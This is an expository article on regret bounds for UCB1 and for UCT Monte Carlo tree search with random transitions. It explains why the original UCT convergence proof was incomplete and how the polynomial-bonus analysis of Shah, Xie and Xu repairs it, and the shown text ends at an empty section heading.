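# Regret guarantees for upper-confidence-bound planning under random transitions, and what they certify about reliability

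## What are regret, upper confidence bounds and Monte Carlo tree search?

Monte Carlo tree search is a family of algorithms that choose an action by simulating many possible futures and comparing the results. Starting from the current situation, the program plays a sequence of actions inside a model of the world and records the reward. It repeats this thousands of times, increasingly simulating the actions that have done well so far. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) dates the modern form to 2006, when Coulom combined random simulation with a growing search tree and Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced a rule for deciding which branch to simulate next. The method first became well known in computer Go and is now also used in planning, optimisation and control.

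The rule for picking branches comes from the theory of the multi-armed bandit, where mathematicians have proved that the reward lost to exploring stays small. A search tree is a harder setting than a bandit, and someone who relies on a planner may care about a different loss from the one in the theorem.

### The bandit problem and its regret

A player faces $K$ slot machines, the "arms". Each pull of arm $i$ pays a random reward between 0 and 1. The rewards of one arm are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the player does not know its mean $\mu_i$. Write $\mu^*$ for the largest of the means, $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ for the gap between the best arm and arm $i$, and $T_i(n)$ for the number of times the player has pulled arm $i$ in the first $n$ pulls. The *cumulative regret* after $n$ pulls is the expected reward lost compared with pulling the best arm every time:

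$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_i \mu_i\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)] = \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)].$$

The right-hand form is the useful one, since it reduces the whole problem to counting how often the player pulls each worse arm. (*Simple regret* is a different quantity: the value lost by the one action that the player finally recommends when the trials are over.)

A player who always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far can get stuck on a worse arm, because after one unlucky pull of the best arm the player may never try it again. Exploring at random for a fixed fraction of the time prevents this, but the player then keeps pulling worse arms forever, so the regret grows in proportion to $n$. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, for a wide class of reward distributions, no strategy can keep the growth below the order of $\log n$, so logarithmic growth is the target. *Finite-time Analysis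 of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) showed that a simple rule, UCB1, reaches it, with a bound that holds after any number of pulls and not only in the limit.

### From Hoeffding's inequality to UCB1

UCB1 rests on a fact about averages. Hoeffding's inequality is a bound on the probability that the average of $s$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 lies far from the true mean. That probability falls exponentially, both in the number of rewards and in the square of the distance:

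$$P(\bar X_s \ge \mu + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2s\varepsilon^2}, \qquad P(\bar X_s \le \mu - \varepsilon) \le e^{-2s\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 rewards, the chance that the average overshoots by at least 0.1 is at most $e^{-2}$, about 14 per cent. With 1,000 rewards it is at most $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. Auer and colleagues use a version of this bound that replaces independence with a slightly weaker condition, that each new reward has mean $\mu$ whatever the earlier rewards were. This condition is reasonable for a slot machine.

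The inequality also works backwards. Fix a failure probability $\delta$ that the player can tolerate and solve $e^{-2s\varepsilon^2} = \delta$ for the distance, which gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2s)}$. Except with probability $\delta$, the true mean lies below the average plus this $\varepsilon$. Now let the tolerance shrink as the trials go on, with $\delta = t^{-4}$ at trial $t$. The distance becomes $\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$, and UCB1 is the instruction to pull the arm with the highest index

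$$\bar X_{i,s} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s}},$$

where $s$ is the number of times the player has pulled arm $i$ so far. The square root is the exploration bonus. At trial 10,000 an arm with 100 pulls has a bonus of 0.43, and an arm with 5,000 pulls has one of 0.06. An arm that the player neglects sees its bonus creep up with $\ln t$ until its turn comes round again. In the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) this way of choosing goes under the name of optimism in the face of uncertainty: treat each arm as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow, then take the best.

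Why does the rule pull a worse arm so rarely? Suppose it pulls a worse arm $i$ at trial $t$. The index of arm $i$ must then be at least as high as the index of the best arm, which requires at least one of the following:

1. the best arm's average lies below its true mean by its full bonus or more;
2. arm $i$'s average lies above its true mean by its full bonus or more;
3. the gap $\Delta_i$ is smaller than twice arm $i$'s bonus, so the arm has had too few pulls for its average to separate it from the best one.

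Twice the bonus is $2\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$, which is no larger than $\Delta_i$ once $s$ reaches $8\ln n/\Delta_i^2$. After that many pulls of arm $i$, a shortage of pulls can no longer be the reason for choosing it, so it is pulled again only if an average is misleading.

Hoeffding's inequality limits each kind of misleading average to probability $t^{-4}$, provided the number of pulls is fixed in advance. Here it is not. The number of pulls is random and depends on the rewards themselves, which the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) marks as the delicate point of the proof. The way round it is to add up the failure probabilities for every pair of pull counts that the two arms could have had. There are fewer than $t^2$ such pairs at trial $t$, so the total is at most $2t^{-2}$, and the sum of that over all trials is at most $\pi^2/3$. This explains the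 odd-looking choice of $t^{-4}$: it is small enough to survive the adding-up. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)] \le \frac{8\ln n}{\Delta_i^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Multiplying by $\Delta_i$ and summing over the arms gives the regret bound: a term $8\ln n/\Delta_i$ for each worse arm, plus a constant.

### What the bound amounts to at 10,000 pulls

If two arms have means 0.55 and 0.45, the gap is 0.1. After 10,000 pulls, the leading term of UCB1's regret bound is $8 \times 9.21/0.1 = 736.8$ and the constant term adds 0.4, so the regret is at most about 737.

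Pulling the worse arm every time would give a regret of 1,000, and choosing an arm by coin toss before each pull would give an expected regret of 500. The bound is correct, but at this sample size it does not establish that UCB1 does better than choosing at random.

| Pulls | UCB1 bound | Choosing at random | Always the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 553 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 737 | 500 | 1,000 |
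| 100,000 | 921 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,106 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The lower rows show the benefit of logarithmic growth. The bound exceeds the worst possible regret until about 7,100 pulls, and the regret from choosing by coin flip until about 15,400. By a million pulls, it is roughly one per cent of the worst possible regret. With a smaller gap, it takes more pulls to reach each of these points. At a gap of 0.05, the bound after 10,000 pulls is about 1,474, while the worst possible regret is 500.

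Much of the slack comes from the proof rather than the rule. For arms that pay 1 with probability 0.55 and 0.45, the leading term of Lai and Robbins's lower limit gives a regret of about 46 at 10,000 pulls, a sixteenth of the 737 for UCB1. The lower limit describes long-run behavior, so 46 cannot simply replace 737, but it does indicate how much room there is. Auer and colleagues ran experiments on this pair of arms, among others. They found that a version of UCB1 that adjusts the bonus to the observed variance did substantially better in nearly all their tests, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. The rule people prefer to use is often slightly different from the one with a proven bound.

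### Decisions in sequence

Pulling an arm leaves the player in front of the same machines, but most decisions change the situation in which the next one is made. The standard model for such decisions is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each step. It also has either a horizon (a fixed number of steps) or a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

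*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, the 2006 paper by Kocsis and Szepesvari that brought bandits into tree search, includes a test problem in which a boat has to cross a grid under fluctuating wind. The boat chooses from seven directions, and each move carries a penalty between 1 and 8.6 depending on its angle to the wind. The best current heading depends on where the boat may end up and which way the wind may blow afterwards.

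The Bellman equation expresses that dependence. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ under the best possible choices, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the same quantity when the first action is $a$. Then

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. If transitions are deterministic, each action has one next state, so no averaging is needed. For a problem with a fixed horizon, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 and the state includes the number of steps remaining.

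With a complete table of $P$ and enough time, a planner can solve the equation directly. In large problems neither is available, so planners work from a *generative model*. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, define this as a randomised program that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a next state drawn according to $P$. They describe it as giving less information than the full table but more than a single stream of real experience, in which an agent cannot go back and try a different action.

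Their own planner samples every action the same number of times in every state it reaches, down to a fixed depth. The size of the resulting tree does not depend on the number of states in the MDP, but it grows exponentially with depth. Kocsis and Szepesvari wanted to sample more selectively. They pointed out that dropping half of the actions at every level would reduce the work by a factor of $2^D$ for a tree of depth $D$, which is about a million at depth 20. Deciding which actions to drop while still sampling them is a bandit problem.

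### One simulation of UCT

UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) treats every state in the tree as a separate bandit whose arms are the actions available there. The payoff of an arm is the total reward that the simulation collects from that point on. When this total can reach $D$ instead of 1, the bonus is multiplied by $D$.

Here is one simulation on a tree with two levels of decisions. At the root the choice is between actions L and R. With deterministic transitions L always leads to state B and R always leads to state C, and each of those again offers two actions. Every simulated game ends in a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth 0. Seven simulations have already run, with these results at the root:

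| Action | Tries | Wins | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.90 |

In the **selection** step, the program takes the action with the highest index, which here is R. L has the better average, but R has been tried only twice, which is too few times to rule it out.

**Expansion.** The simulation is now at C, where one of the two actions has been tried once and the other never. An untried action has an infinite bonus by convention, so the program takes it and adds the resulting state to the tree as a new leaf.

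**Evaluation.** The program has no statistics for positions beyond the leaf, so it either finishes the game with random moves or uses a neural network to estimate the leaf's value. Suppose the random playout ends in a win.

The **backup** step uses the result to update the statistics along the path. At C, the new action now has one try and an average of 1. At the root, R goes from one win in two tries to two wins in three, which raises its average from 0.50 to 0.67. L's figures stay the same except for its bonus, which grows slightly because the root has now had eight visits.

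The next simulation starts from the root with the updated numbers. When time runs out, Kocsis and Szepesvari's version returns the root action with the highest average. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, study a variant without the expansion step, in which every simulation runs to the same depth $H$ and ends with a value estimate. This variant is easier to analyze than a tree that grows unevenly, but it differs from what most working programs do.

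In the tree, the average payoff for R depends on which actions the program selects at C. As the program learns which action at C is better, it selects that action more often, and the payoffs of R drift upwards even though the game hasn't changed. R is therefore an arm of a *non-stationary* bandit, and the condition that each new reward has the same mean whatever came before no longer holds. Kocsis and Szepesvari recognised this drift and argued that a logarithmic bonus with a suitable constant could compensate for it, but Shah and colleagues found their proof incomplete.

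### Adding chance

If transitions are random, action R might lead to C with probability 0.8 and to another state, D, with probability 0.2. The tree then has two types of node. The program chooses an action by its index at a *decision node*, and the simulator draws the next state at the *chance node* that follows. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) models each step of the search as a layer of selection followed by a layer of random transitions with fixed probabilities.

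The program selects R at the root as before, then calls the simulator. Four times in five the simulator returns C, and the simulation continues as described. Otherwise it returns D. If D is new, the program adds it to the tree as a leaf and evaluates it. If D is already in the tree, the program picks an action there using D's own statistics. The backup adds the result to the statistics of R and of the state that occurred, so R's average combines results from C and D.

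The true value of a chance node is the average of its children's values, weighted by their probabilities. The planner does not have the probabilities, so it uses frequencies. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write the estimate after $n$ tries of an action as

$$\widehat Q_n = \text{average reward} + \gamma \sum_{s'} \frac{N_{s'}}{n}\,\widehat V(s'),$$

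where $N_{s'}$ is the number of times the simulator returned $s'$ and $\widehat V(s')$ is the current estimate of that state's value.

Errors can now come from both the value estimates and the outcome frequencies. Suppose C is worth 0.9, D is worth 0.1, and the planner knows both values exactly, with no rewards along the way and no discounting. R is then worth $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. After three tries there is still a 51 per cent chance that D has never come up, in which case the estimate is 0.9. After ten tries that chance is 11 per cent. The exploration bonus does not directly correct this error, because it depends on how often the planner has tried R, not on how often each outcome has followed. An outcome with probability 0.01 will have occurred only about ten times after its action has been tried a thousand times.

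### Regret in the simulator and regret in the world

In the casino, a regret of 737 is lost money. In a planner, where the pulls are simulations, the same regret arises if the program runs about 7,370 of its 10,000 simulations on the worse action. At a millisecond per simulation, this wastes about seven seconds of computing time, along with any information that a better use of that time could have produced, but no actual reward is lost.

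Feldman and Domshlak (2012) write in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* that the rewards collected during simulation are "fictitious", so cumulative regret does not seem to be the right objective for a planner. The real loss comes afterwards, when the agent carries out the recommended action. With the two arms above, the loss per real decision is 0 if the recommendation was right and 0.1 if it was wrong. Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*. Cumulative regret suits cases in which the actions tried during the search have real consequences, as when a robot has no simulator and must learn on its own hardware.

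Feldman and Domshlak are right about the objective, but simulated regret is still useful inside the tree. The average payoff at each state is used to estimate the value of the action above it, and every simulation of a worse action pulls that average below the state's true value. In an ordinary bandit the expected shortfall is exactly $R_n/n$, so a regret of 737 over 10,000 simulations would put the average about 0.074 below the value of the best action. Low regret at the lower nodes therefore helps make the values at the upper nodes accurate, which is why proofs about UCT repeatedly use it.

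Because of this link, the term "regret" is also used more loosely. Cömer and colleagues plot the difference between the best achievable value and the simulated average and call it regret. The "regret concentration" in their title means that this average is unlikely to lie far from the best achievable value, which is a claim about the accuracy of an estimate. Dam and colleagues distinguish the value lost by taking the recommended action, $V^*(s_0) - Q^*(s_0,\hat a)$, from the error in the estimated value of the root, $V^*(s_0) - \widehat V(s_0)$. Their convergence theorem, with rate $n^{-1/2}$, applies to the error in the root value.

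## Why did the bandit guarantee fail inside a search tree, and how was it repaired?

UCT came with a theorem, which Kocsis and Szepesvari stated in 2006 for every finite-horizon MDP, whether its transitions are deterministic or random. The setting has a horizon of $D$ steps, $K$ actions in each state, rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a UCB1 bonus multiplied by $D$. According to the theorem, after $n$ simulations the expected average payoff at the root differs from the optimal value by a term of order $\log n/n$, and the probability that the action with the highest average is not the best one falls to zero at a polynomial rate in $n$.

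The claim about the average is strong because the shortfall $R_n/n$ is of the same order for UCB1 in an ordinary bandit. A tree of any depth would therefore converge as fast as an ordinary bandit, apart from a constant factor. The claim about the final action is weaker than it sounds, because the failure probability falls as a power of $1/n$ with an exponent proportional to $(\Delta/36)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. For a gap of 0.1, the exponent is less than a hundred-thousandth of $\rho$, a constant that the paper does not compute.

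In the experiments that accompanied the theorem, UCT found the correct move on random two-player game trees after about as many leaf evaluations as alpha-beta search, the standard exact method for such games. But these tests used a different bonus, $(\ln t/s)^{(D+d)/(2D+d)}$, where $D$ is the estimated remaining length of the game and $d$ is the depth of the node. The exponent equals the usual $1/2$ only at the root node. The tests are evidence that the method works on such trees, but they neither support nor undermine the theorem.

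### What each level must hand to the next

The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree, one level at a time. At each node it needs the payoffs of every action to satisfy what Kocsis and Szepesvari call drift conditions, which let payoffs change over time within limits. Write $\bar X_{i,s}$ for the average of the first $s$ payoffs of action $i$. The expected value of this average must converge to a limit $\mu_i$ as $s$ grows. The average must also stay about as close to its limit as an average of independent rewards would:

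$$P(\bar X_{i,s} \ge \mu_i + c_{t,s}) \le t^{-4}, \qquad P(\bar X_{i,s} \le \mu_i - c_{t,s}) \le t^{-4}, \qquad c_{t,s} = 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{s}}.$$

With $C_p = 1/\sqrt2$, the distance $c_{t,s}$ is the UCB1 bonus, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the condition holds for independent rewards. A larger $C_p$ increases the distance to allow for drift.

Under these conditions the counting argument behind UCB1 goes through almost unchanged. The expected number of times that the program picks a worse action $i$ in $n$ visits is at most

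$$\frac{16\,C_p^2\ln n}{(\Delta_i/2)^2} + 2N_0 + \frac{\pi^2}{3},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of tries after which the bonus is at least twice the remaining drift. With $C_p = 1/\sqrt2$ the leading term is $32\ln n/\Delta_i^2$, four times the figure for a stationary bandit, since the formula uses only half of the gap. Because the program rarely picks worse actions, the node's own average payoff converges to the value of its best action. The error is of order $\log n/n$, plus whatever drift remains in the payoffs of that best action.

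So far this only gives convergence. For the parent node to be a bandit of the same kind, the child's average must also concentrate around its expectation. Kocsis and Szepesvari state that, for a fixed $\delta$ and a sufficiently large $n$, the sum of $n$ payoffs exceeds its expectation by $9\sqrt{2n\ln(2/\delta)}$ or more with probability at most $\delta$, and that the same bound holds for falling below it. Solving for $\delta$ shows that the average is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/162}$, and too low by that much with the same bound. This has the exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality, but with $1/162$ in the exponent instead of 2.

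The proof then proceeds by induction on the depth of the tree. A tree with one level of decisions is an ordinary bandit with independent rewards. If the results hold for all trees of depth $D-1$, the payoffs that reach the root of a tree of depth $D$ satisfy the drift conditions, so the results hold there too. The induction depends on deriving an exponential tail at each level from the exponential tail at the level below.

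As stated, the concentration theorem does not quite meet the drift conditions. It fixes $\delta$ first and then holds for large enough $n$, but the drift conditions need a failure probability of $t^{-4}$, which keeps shrinking as the search proceeds.

### Payoffs that depend on earlier payoffs

Dependence between payoffs is a harder problem than drift, which the conditions allow for. Suppose node C offers two actions that win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. After one try of each, both have the same bonus, so if only one won, the third visit goes to that action. The third payoff then has mean 0.6 if the better action won and 0.4 if the worse one did, so it depends on the first two results.

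Averages concentrate exponentially when their errors are unrelated and mostly cancel. But at C, early bad luck can send many later visits to the worse action, and those visits all shift the average in the same direction.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2022), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, the journal version of their 2019 preprint, traced the fault to the derivation of exponential concentration. The conference paper on UCT omits most of its proofs for lack of space, but a longer version from the same year derives this result from a lemma that requires a sequence of random variables to be conditionally independent, and in this setting they are not. Because the proof of the main theorem applies the concentration result at every level, they call the proof "incorrect as stated". The preprint cites Szepesvári himself for the proof's incompleteness.

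Shah and colleagues argue that exponential concentration, the intermediate claim in the faulty proof, may be impossible to prove because it fails even in an ordinary bandit with independent rewards. They do not show that UCT with a logarithmic bonus converges to a wrong value, so the theorem may still be true.

### How a good arm gets lost

In the earlier example, two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. If the better arm pays nothing every time UCB1 pulls it, its average is 0 and its index is just the bonus, $\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$. UCB1 pulls it again only when that bonus exceeds the other arm's index, which is at least about 0.45. So UCB1 pulls the better arm at most about $2\ln n/0.45^2 \approx 9.9\ln n$ times in the first $n$ pulls. For 10,000 pulls, that is at most about 91, and the rest go to the worse arm.

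How likely is this? Each loss has probability 0.45, so the whole losing streak has probability of at least about

$$0.45^{\,9.9\ln n} \approx n^{-7.9}.$$

The streak needs only logarithmically many losses because UCB1 pulls the arm only logarithmically many times. When it occurs, the overall average is about 0.1 too low, however large $n$ is. An exponential bound would require the probability of such an error to fall like $e^{-cn}$ for some positive constant $c$, but the streak's probability is about $n^{-7.9}$, which eventually exceeds every function of that form. At 10,000 pulls, the streak has a probability of about $10^{-32}$, while Hoeffding's inequality would limit the probability of an error this large to about $10^{-87}$ if the rewards were independent.

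Both numbers are negligible for anyone who plays this bandit once, but they are larger when the bonus is smaller. Halving the bonus divides the exponent by four and raises the probability at 10,000 pulls to about $10^{-8}$.

*Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* (Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári, 2009) analysed this effect in general. It is the strongest evidence against the proof of the claim, which Szepesvári also co-authored. The conference version, *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments* (2007), already warned that rules with logarithmic expected regret look less attractive once the risk of a much larger regret is considered. *Robustness of anytime bandit policies* (Salomon and Audibert, 2011) restates the result for UCB1. For a large enough constant $C$, the regret exceeds $C\log n$ with probability at most $1/(\log n)^{C'}$,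 where $C'$ depends on $C$ and on the arms. A lower bound of the same form holds for most bandit problems, so a sharper proof could not remove the effect.

A bound that shrinks as a power of $\log n$ shrinks slowly. With the power of 3 that Audibert and colleagues proved for UCB1, going from 10,000 pulls to a million reduces the bound by a factor of only 3.4. The power of $n$ in the losing streak above is consistent with this, because a regret proportional to $n$ is much larger than a regret of $C\log n$ and correspondingly rarer. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) describes such a regret distribution as heavy-tailed.

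The lower bound holds only under a condition, which is met, for example, when the best arm can give a reward below the second-best arm's average. If it never could, no run of bad luck would bring its observed average below the second-best arm's true average. When the rewards are wins and losses, the condition is almost always met, since the best action can lose.

A polynomial tail at a lower node breaks the proof at its parent. The drift conditions must hold for every pair of $s$ and $t$, including actions that the parent has tried only $s$ times in a very large number $t$ of visits. With a logarithmic bonus, an action that looks bad normally gets about $\log t$ tries. The proof requires the probability that the average of those tries is off by more than the bonus to be at most $t^{-4}$. If the average comes from a bandit further down with a polynomial tail, that probability is some power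 of $1/\log t$ instead. The argument for UCB1 adds up the failure probabilities over all trials, and a sum of powers of $1/\log t$ grows without limit, so the bound on the number of bad choices is lost.

### Not knowing the number of trials

Salomon and Audibert showed that no *anytime* rule, meaning one that does not use the total number of pulls $n$, can do better than UCB1 at the inner nodes. If the rewards can have any distribution between 0 and 1, no such rule can keep the probability that the regret exceeds $C\log n/\Delta$ below $1/f(n)$ for a function $f$ that grows faster than every power of $\log n$.

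The argument compares two worlds in which arm 1 has mean 0.45. Arm 2 has mean 0.35 in world A, so arm 1 is best there, but it has mean 0.55 in world B. A rule that works well in world A must try arm 2 only about $\log N$ times in the first $N$ pulls. In world B, those few tries may happen to give the same results as they would in world A. Each try multiplies the probability of this coincidence by a constant factor, so the probability is at least some power of $1/N$. When the coincidence happens, the rule behaves as it would in world A and spends nearly all of the first $N$ pulls on arm 1, even though arm 2 is better.

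Let $N$ be a suitable multiple of $\log n$. With probability at least a power of $1/N$, which is a power of $1/\log n$, the rule has already used arm 1 by pull $N$ more often than a regret of order $\log n$ allows for all $n$ pulls. This happens near the start of the run, and a rule without access to $n$ cannot adjust its early exploration to the length of the run.

A rule that uses $n$ can avoid the problem. Replacing $2\ln t$ with $2\ln n$ in the UCB1 bonus makes the program explore much more at the start, and the regret is then of order $\log n$ with probability at least $1 - 1/n$, up to constants. This remedy is mostly unavailable in a search tree because, as Salomon and Audibert point out, the number of simulations from the root may be known in advance, but not the number that will pass through a given inner node. Their other remedy is to give the rule the mean reward of the best arm,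 but in a tree that is the value of the node, which the search is trying to find. Even when $n$ is known, no rule can keep its regret at order $\log n$ with probability significantly above $1 - 1/n$.

Shah and colleagues conclude from this that exponential concentration is infeasible for any rule that does not use the horizon. That conclusion should be restricted to rules with logarithmic regret. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) showed how much thinner the tail can be if a rule explores more and so has higher expected regret. If the expected regret may grow like $n^b$ for some positive $b$ up to 1/2, there are rules for which the probability of a regret above $x$ falls roughly like $e^{-x^b}$, even when the horizon $n$ is unknown. Their main results concern arms with fixed means, and their extension to changing rewards covers a shift common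 to all arms, whereas in a search tree each action's rewards drift separately.

### A bonus to match the tail

Shah and colleagues gave up both the exponential tail and the logarithmic regret. They assume only a polynomial tail at each node and choose the bonus to match that tail. They analyze a discounted MDP with deterministic transitions, a finite set of actions and bounded rewards, and treat random transitions in an appendix.

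The conditions on the payoffs of each action are these. The expected average converges to a limit $\mu_i$, as before. The average of $n$ payoffs also stays near $\mu_i$, in the sense that there are constants $\eta$ (at least 1/2 and below 1), $\xi > 0$ and $\beta > 1$ with

$$P\bigl(\bar X_{i,n} \ge \mu_i + z\,n^{\eta-1}\bigr) \le \beta z^{-\xi}, \qquad P\bigl(\bar X_{i,n} \le \mu_i - z\,n^{\eta-1}\bigr) \le \beta z^{-\xi}$$

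for every $n \ge 1$ and $z \ge 1$. The constant $\eta$ sets the scale of ordinary fluctuations, $\xi$ sets how fast larger ones become rare, and $\beta$ is a multiplier. With $\eta = 1/2$ and 10,000 payoffs, $z = 10$ corresponds to an average that is off by 0.1, and the condition limits the probability of that to $\beta/10^\xi$ in each direction. Independent bounded rewards satisfy the condition with $\eta = 1/2$ and any finite $\xi$, since an exponential tail eventually lies below every power.

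The bonus follows in the same way as the UCB1 bonus followed from Hoeffding's inequality. Fix a failure probability of $t^{-\alpha}$ at visit $t$ and solve $\beta/z^\xi = t^{-\alpha}$, which gives $z = \beta^{1/\xi}t^{\alpha/\xi}$. For an action with $s$ tries, the matching error in the average is $z\,s^{\eta-1}$, and this becomes the bonus:

$$B_{t,s} = \beta^{1/\xi}\,\frac{t^{\alpha/\xi}}{s^{1-\eta}}.$$

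Shah and colleagues set $\alpha = \xi\eta(1-\eta)$. When $\eta = 1/2$, $\alpha/\xi$ is 1/4 and the bonus is of order $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$. This replaces the $\log t$ in UCT's bonus, which is of order $\sqrt{(\log t)/s}$, with $\sqrt{t}$.

| Visits to the node | Tries of the action | $\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$ | $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
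| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.53 | 3.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

The last column leaves out the multiplier $\beta^{1/\xi}$. Even so, a neglected action is tried again much sooner. In the losing-streak example, UCB1 tried the better arm at most 91 times in 10,000 pulls. The polynomial bonus would give that arm about 330 tries even if it lost every one, and the number grows like $\sqrt n$ instead of $\ln n$. A streak long enough to hide the better arm is therefore less likely, as Simchi-Levi and colleagues found for rules that allow more regret.

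In an ordinary bandit, the new bonus does worse on average than UCB1's. A worse arm with a gap of 0.1 may take up to $400\sqrt n$ pulls before the new bonus is small enough to rule it out, compared with $800\ln n$ for UCB1. Over a million total pulls, these bounds are 400,000 and about 11,000.

Shah and colleagues observe that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used a bonus that scales as $t^{1/2}/s$, which they call qualitatively similar to theirs. Both bonuses grow as a power of $t$. However, their theorem doesn't cover AlphaGo Zero's bonus, because it divides by $s^{1-\eta}$, where $1-\eta$ is at most 1/2, and AlphaGo Zero divides by $s$.

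### The theorem for a single node

The central result is about one non-stationary bandit. Suppose the payoffs lie between $-R$ and $R$, satisfy the two conditions above, and have a unique best action. Suppose also that $\alpha > 2$ and $\xi\eta(1-\eta) \le \alpha < \xi(1-\eta)$. Then the average payoff of the whole node, over all the actions that the program picks there, satisfies conditions of the same form with new constants

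$$\eta' = \frac{\alpha}{\xi(1-\eta)}, \qquad \xi' = \alpha - 1,$$

and a larger $\beta'$.

The proof first counts the picks of worse actions. After a worse action has had about $(2\beta^{1/\xi}t^{\alpha/\xi}/\Delta_i)^{1/(1-\eta)}$ tries, its bonus is no more than half the gap, and the probability that its index exceeds the best value $\mu^*$ is at most $t^{-\alpha}$. Adding up over the possible numbers of tries costs a factor of $t$, for the same reason as in the proof for UCB1. What remains is a sum of terms $2t^{1-\alpha}$ over all visits, which is finite only if $\alpha > 2$. The expected number of picks of action $i$ is therefore at most

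$$\Bigl(\frac{2\beta^{1/\xi}}{\Delta_i}\Bigr)^{\frac{1}{1-\eta}} n^{\frac{\alpha}{\xi(1-\eta)}} + \frac{2}{\alpha-2} + 1.$$

With $\eta = 1/2$ and $\alpha = \xi/4$, the bound on the number of times a worse action is picked grows as $\sqrt n$. Each such pick changes the total by at most $2R$, so the expected average has an error of order at most $\sqrt n/n = n^{-1/2}$, plus the drift that remains in the best action.

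Proving concentration also requires a bound on the total's shortfall. This is at most the shortfall that the best action alone would have had over $n$ tries, plus $2R$ for every try of another action. The first part has a polynomial tail with exponent $\xi$ by assumption. For the second, the probability that a worse action gets more than $u$ tries is at most a sum of terms $t^{-\alpha}$ starting near $t = u$, which is of order $u^{1-\alpha}$. This tail is the thicker of the two, so the new exponent is $\alpha - 1$.

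The repair works because it does not assume that an action's successive payoffs are independent. It makes an assumption only about the distribution of their average after $n$ tries, however the payoffs arose, and the theorem's conclusion has the same form as that assumption. The 2006 proof followed the same plan, but the tail in its conclusion had to be exponential.

### From the leaves to the root

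Every simulation ends at depth $H$, where the leaf evaluation $\hat V$ returns a fixed number for each state. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest error of $\hat V$ over all states.

At the lowest decision nodes, an action's payoff is a random reward plus the discounted value of a leaf. The rewards are independent and the leaf value is constant, so the conditions hold with $\eta = 1/2$ and any $\xi$ the proof needs. The single-node theorem then shows that the average payoff of each of these nodes satisfies the conditions with a smaller $\xi$. One level up, an action's payoff is an independent reward plus the discounted payoff from the node below. Shah and colleagues prove in a lemma that adding an independent bounded reward to a payoff sequence that satisfies the conditions leaves $\eta$ and $\xi$ unchanged and only increases $\beta$. The theorem therefore applies at this level too, and at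 every level up to the root.

It remains to identify the limit. At each level the average converges to the value of the best action, computed from the limits one level below. That is one application of the Bellman equation. The average at the root therefore converges to the result of $H$ such applications, starting from the leaf evaluation. Each application multiplies the largest possible error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so after $H$ of them an error of $\varepsilon_0$ has shrunk to at most $\gamma^H\varepsilon_0$. Together the two parts give

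$$\bigl|\mathbb E[\hat V_n(s)] - V^*(s)\bigr| \le \gamma^H\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{\eta-1}),$$

and at $\eta = 1/2$ the second term is $O(n^{-1/2})$.

More simulations reduce only the second term. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a depth of 5, up to 77 per cent of the leaf error remains however long the search runs. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent requires a depth of 45.

This rate is slower than the one from 2006. Ignoring constants, the error bound at a million simulations is $n^{-1/2} = 0.001$, compared with about 0.000014 for the earlier $\log n/n$ rate. Halving the bound takes four times as many simulations. The theorem covers the estimated value of the root, not the choice of action. It also assumes a unique best action at every node, so the bound as stated does not apply if two actions tie for best anywhere in the tree. Its constants depend on the smallest gap in value between the best action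 and the next best at any node.

### The price of depth

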